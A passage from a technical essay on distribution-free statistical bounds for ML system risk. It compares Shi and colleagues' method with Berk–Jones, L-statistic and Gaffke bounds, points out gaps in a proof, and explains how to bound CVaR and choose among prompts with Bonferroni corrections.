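Shi and colleagues used 200 validation examples, 500 test examples and δ = 0.1, and required the risk to be at most α = 0.4. The systems label objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments and tumours in medical images, and the loss is the share of true labels or tumour pixels that the system misses. "Risk gap" is the average distance between α and the test risk over 1,000 trials, and "coverage" is the share of trials in which the test risk was at most α. These are the results for MS-COCO.

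| Method | Risk gap, CVaR at 0.8 | Coverage | Risk gap, VaR-interval 0.85 to 0.95 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single order statistics | 0.339 | 1.000 | 0.390 | 1.000 |
| Berk–Jones, one-sided truncation | 0.325 | 1.000 | 0.310 | 1.000 |
| Berk–Jones, two-sided truncation | not applicable | not applicable | 0.309 | 1.000 |
| L-statistic | not reported | 0.841 | not applicable | not applicable |
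| Shi and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.959 | 0.066 | 0.904 |

A smaller gap is better because a system can always reduce its risk by listing more labels. For the VaR-interval, the system listed an average of 3.1 kinds of object per photograph with the new method and 5.1 with two-sided Berk–Jones. The improvement was smaller on the other datasets. On Reddit comments, for example, the gap for the VaR-interval fell from 0.398 to 0.254. The new method's coverage was above 0.9 on all three datasets for both measures.

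Shi and colleagues are too harsh in judging the L-statistic method invalid because its coverage was only about 0.84 on each dataset. The method bounds the population risk, but they measured coverage against the risk on 500 test examples, which has its own random error. The difference between the validation estimate and the test risk therefore has a variance proportional to 1/200 + 1/500, not 1/200. This makes a margin of 1.28 standard errors equivalent to only 1.08, so even an ideal bound on the population risk would cover the test risk in about 86% of trials. The small remaining shortfall could come from the sample size or from the margin. Both papers print a general variance formula that does not depend on the losses and is correct only when they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

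### A gap in the proof

Shi and colleagues' proof assumes that the true counts are equally likely to hold any position in the ranked list of possibilities. The counts are uniform before anyone sees the validation losses, but the ranking depends on those losses. If the larger validation loss in the example were 0.80 instead of 0.30, a count of 0, 2, 0 would give a mean of 0.80 and a count of 1, 0, 1 would give 0.55, so 1, 0, 1 would move into third place.

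The order changes in an unhelpful way. The counts 0, 2, 0 come third only when the middle bin is narrower than the top bin, and future losses are less likely to land in a narrower bin. Similarly, the counts 1, 0, 1 come third only when the top bin is narrower than the middle bin.

According to the proof, the true counts should be among the first three in the list with probability at least 1/2. For losses distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the exact probability is 19/48, or about 40%. The final bound still holds with probability 5/8, more than the required 1/2, because moving each future loss to the top of its bin makes the bound more conservative. This example disproves a step in the proof but not the theorem.

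The argument is sound for VaR because the bound depends only on which bin contains the relevant future loss, and the order of the bins never changes. The published proof does not establish the guarantee for the mean, CVaR or VaR-intervals, but experiments support it.

The last step, choosing a setting, has a similar gap. Shi and colleagues take this step from Bates and colleagues, whose argument relies on the fixed setting at which the population risk crosses α. But the setting at which the test risk crosses α varies between test sets.

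### Gaffke's bound on the mean

As the number of future queries m grows, their risk approaches the population risk, and the shares of future losses in the bins behave like the gaps between n random points on the interval from 0 to 1. For the mean, the method then has a simple form:

1. Draw n uniform random numbers, which divide the interval into n + 1 gaps.
2. Multiply each validation loss by one gap and the largest possible loss by the remaining gap, and add the results.
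3. Repeat many times and take the 1 − δ quantile of the sums.

(Shi and colleagues' appendix uses the lower end of each bin in this limit, evidently a slip, since the rest of the paper uses the upper end.)

This upper bound follows from Gaffke's 2005 test. Gaffke conjectured that the test is valid at every sample size. Learned-Miller and Thomas studied the resulting bound in 2019 but could not prove the conjecture in general. The shortcut in Shi and colleagues' proof would have settled it in a few lines. Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved the conjecture in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. The losses must be independent but need not come from the same distribution.

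For a sample of two, Gaffke's bound needs no simulation. If θ is higher than both losses, the weighted sum reaches θ with probability (1 − θ)² / ((1 − X(1))(1 − X(2))). For losses of 0.10 and 0.30, setting this probability to 0.05 gives a bound of θ ≈ 0.82. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound on the mean is looser, at 0.84, and no other choice of heights for the curve would improve on it for these two losses.

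The difference is larger in the 100-loss example, where Gaffke's bound on the mean is about 0.11, compared with 0.161 for Berk–Jones. For prompts A and B, which both averaged 0.06 on 500 queries, Gaffke's bound is roughly 0.066 for A and 0.076 for B. The empirical Bernstein bound is 0.080 for A and 0.098 for B, and Hoeffding's is 0.115 for both.

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, proved that for large samples the interval is as narrow as the usual normal one. It was also the shortest interval in their simulations. For pass/fail losses, it has the same endpoints as the Clopper–Pearson interval. They also showed that another valid interval is never wider and sometimes narrower, but they expect the improvement to matter little in practice. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality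 of Gaffke's Bound*, proved that any better bound would have to rank some samples differently from best to worst. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides Python and R packages for scores with a fixed set of values, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

### A Bayesian reading

Before the proof appeared, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, reached the same weighted sum using Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about the loss distribution with probabilities. The average of the random sum is the total of the n losses plus the largest possible loss, divided by n + 1, which is 0.085 in the 100-loss example. Conformal risk control uses this average to limit the expected loss averaged over validation sets. Snell and Griffiths instead recommend a high quantile of the sum, which allows for an unlucky sample.

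They conclude that, given the observed losses, the true mean is below the 95% quantile with probability at least 95%, whatever the user believed beforehand. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) repeats this claim, but the claim cannot be true for every prior belief. A user who was already certain that the mean loss is 0.5 would still be certain after seeing 100 losses of 0.02, even though the 95% quantile would be about 0.05. The argument again assumes that the losses give no information about the gaps. Vlassis and Thomas's result justifies the same bound in a different sense, which is that it fails for at most 5% of validation sets.

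### From the mean to CVaR

Gaffke's bound covers only the mean, and no published proof appears to extend the random-gap method to CVaR. But Gaffke's bound can still be used to bound CVaR, because by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, CVaR at β is at most t + E[(X − t)₊] / (1 − β) for any fixed cut-off t. The expectation is the mean of a loss between 0 and 1 − t, so Gaffke's bound applies to it. The resulting CVaR bound holds at every sample size, provided the company chooses t without looking at the validation losses.

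For the 100 losses with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the bound depends on t as follows.

| Method | Bound on CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.79 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.605 |
| Gaffke's bound, t = 0 | 0.57 |
| Gaffke's bound, t = 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Gaffke's bound, t = 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Random gaps applied directly to CVaR (no proof) | 0.44 |
| L-statistic (approximate) | 0.41 |

A good cut-off brings the bound close to those from the approximate methods, and even t = 0 gives a tighter bound than Berk–Jones. A cut-off that is too high can do worse. The best choice is near the VaR at β, which the company could estimate from earlier data. It could also try three cut-offs at δ/3 each and keep the lowest bound.

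### Which of these methods can choose a prompt

The L-statistic method and Shi and colleagues' method both choose a setting from an ordered scale, where moving in one direction never increases any loss. They can therefore search for the point where the bound reaches α without dividing δ among the settings. Prompts have no such order, because a new instruction may improve some replies and worsen others.

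The bounds themselves do not require the prompts to be ordered. A company with 25 prompts can use any of these bounds with the Bonferroni correction, as long as each prompt's bound is valid at level δ/25.

Heights tuned on separate data meet this condition, and all 25 prompts can share one list of them. Gaffke's bound also meets it, for the mean and for CVaR with a fixed cut-off. In the 100-loss example with t = 0.2, dividing δ by 25 raises the CVaR bound from 0.44 to about 0.57, which is still below the Berk–Jones bound for a single prompt.

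The L-statistic bound is riskier to use this way. At δ/25 = 0.002, its margin depends on the far tail of the normal approximation, where small errors can multiply the failure probability. Shi and colleagues' bound would first need a complete proof, except for VaR, where the binomial test already bounds the population risk.

Unlike the curve, a bound made for one measure also can't be used for others. A company that wants to report the mean and two CVaRs for each of 25 prompts needs 75 bounds at δ/75 each, whereas 25 Berk–Jones curves at δ/25 each cover all three measures.
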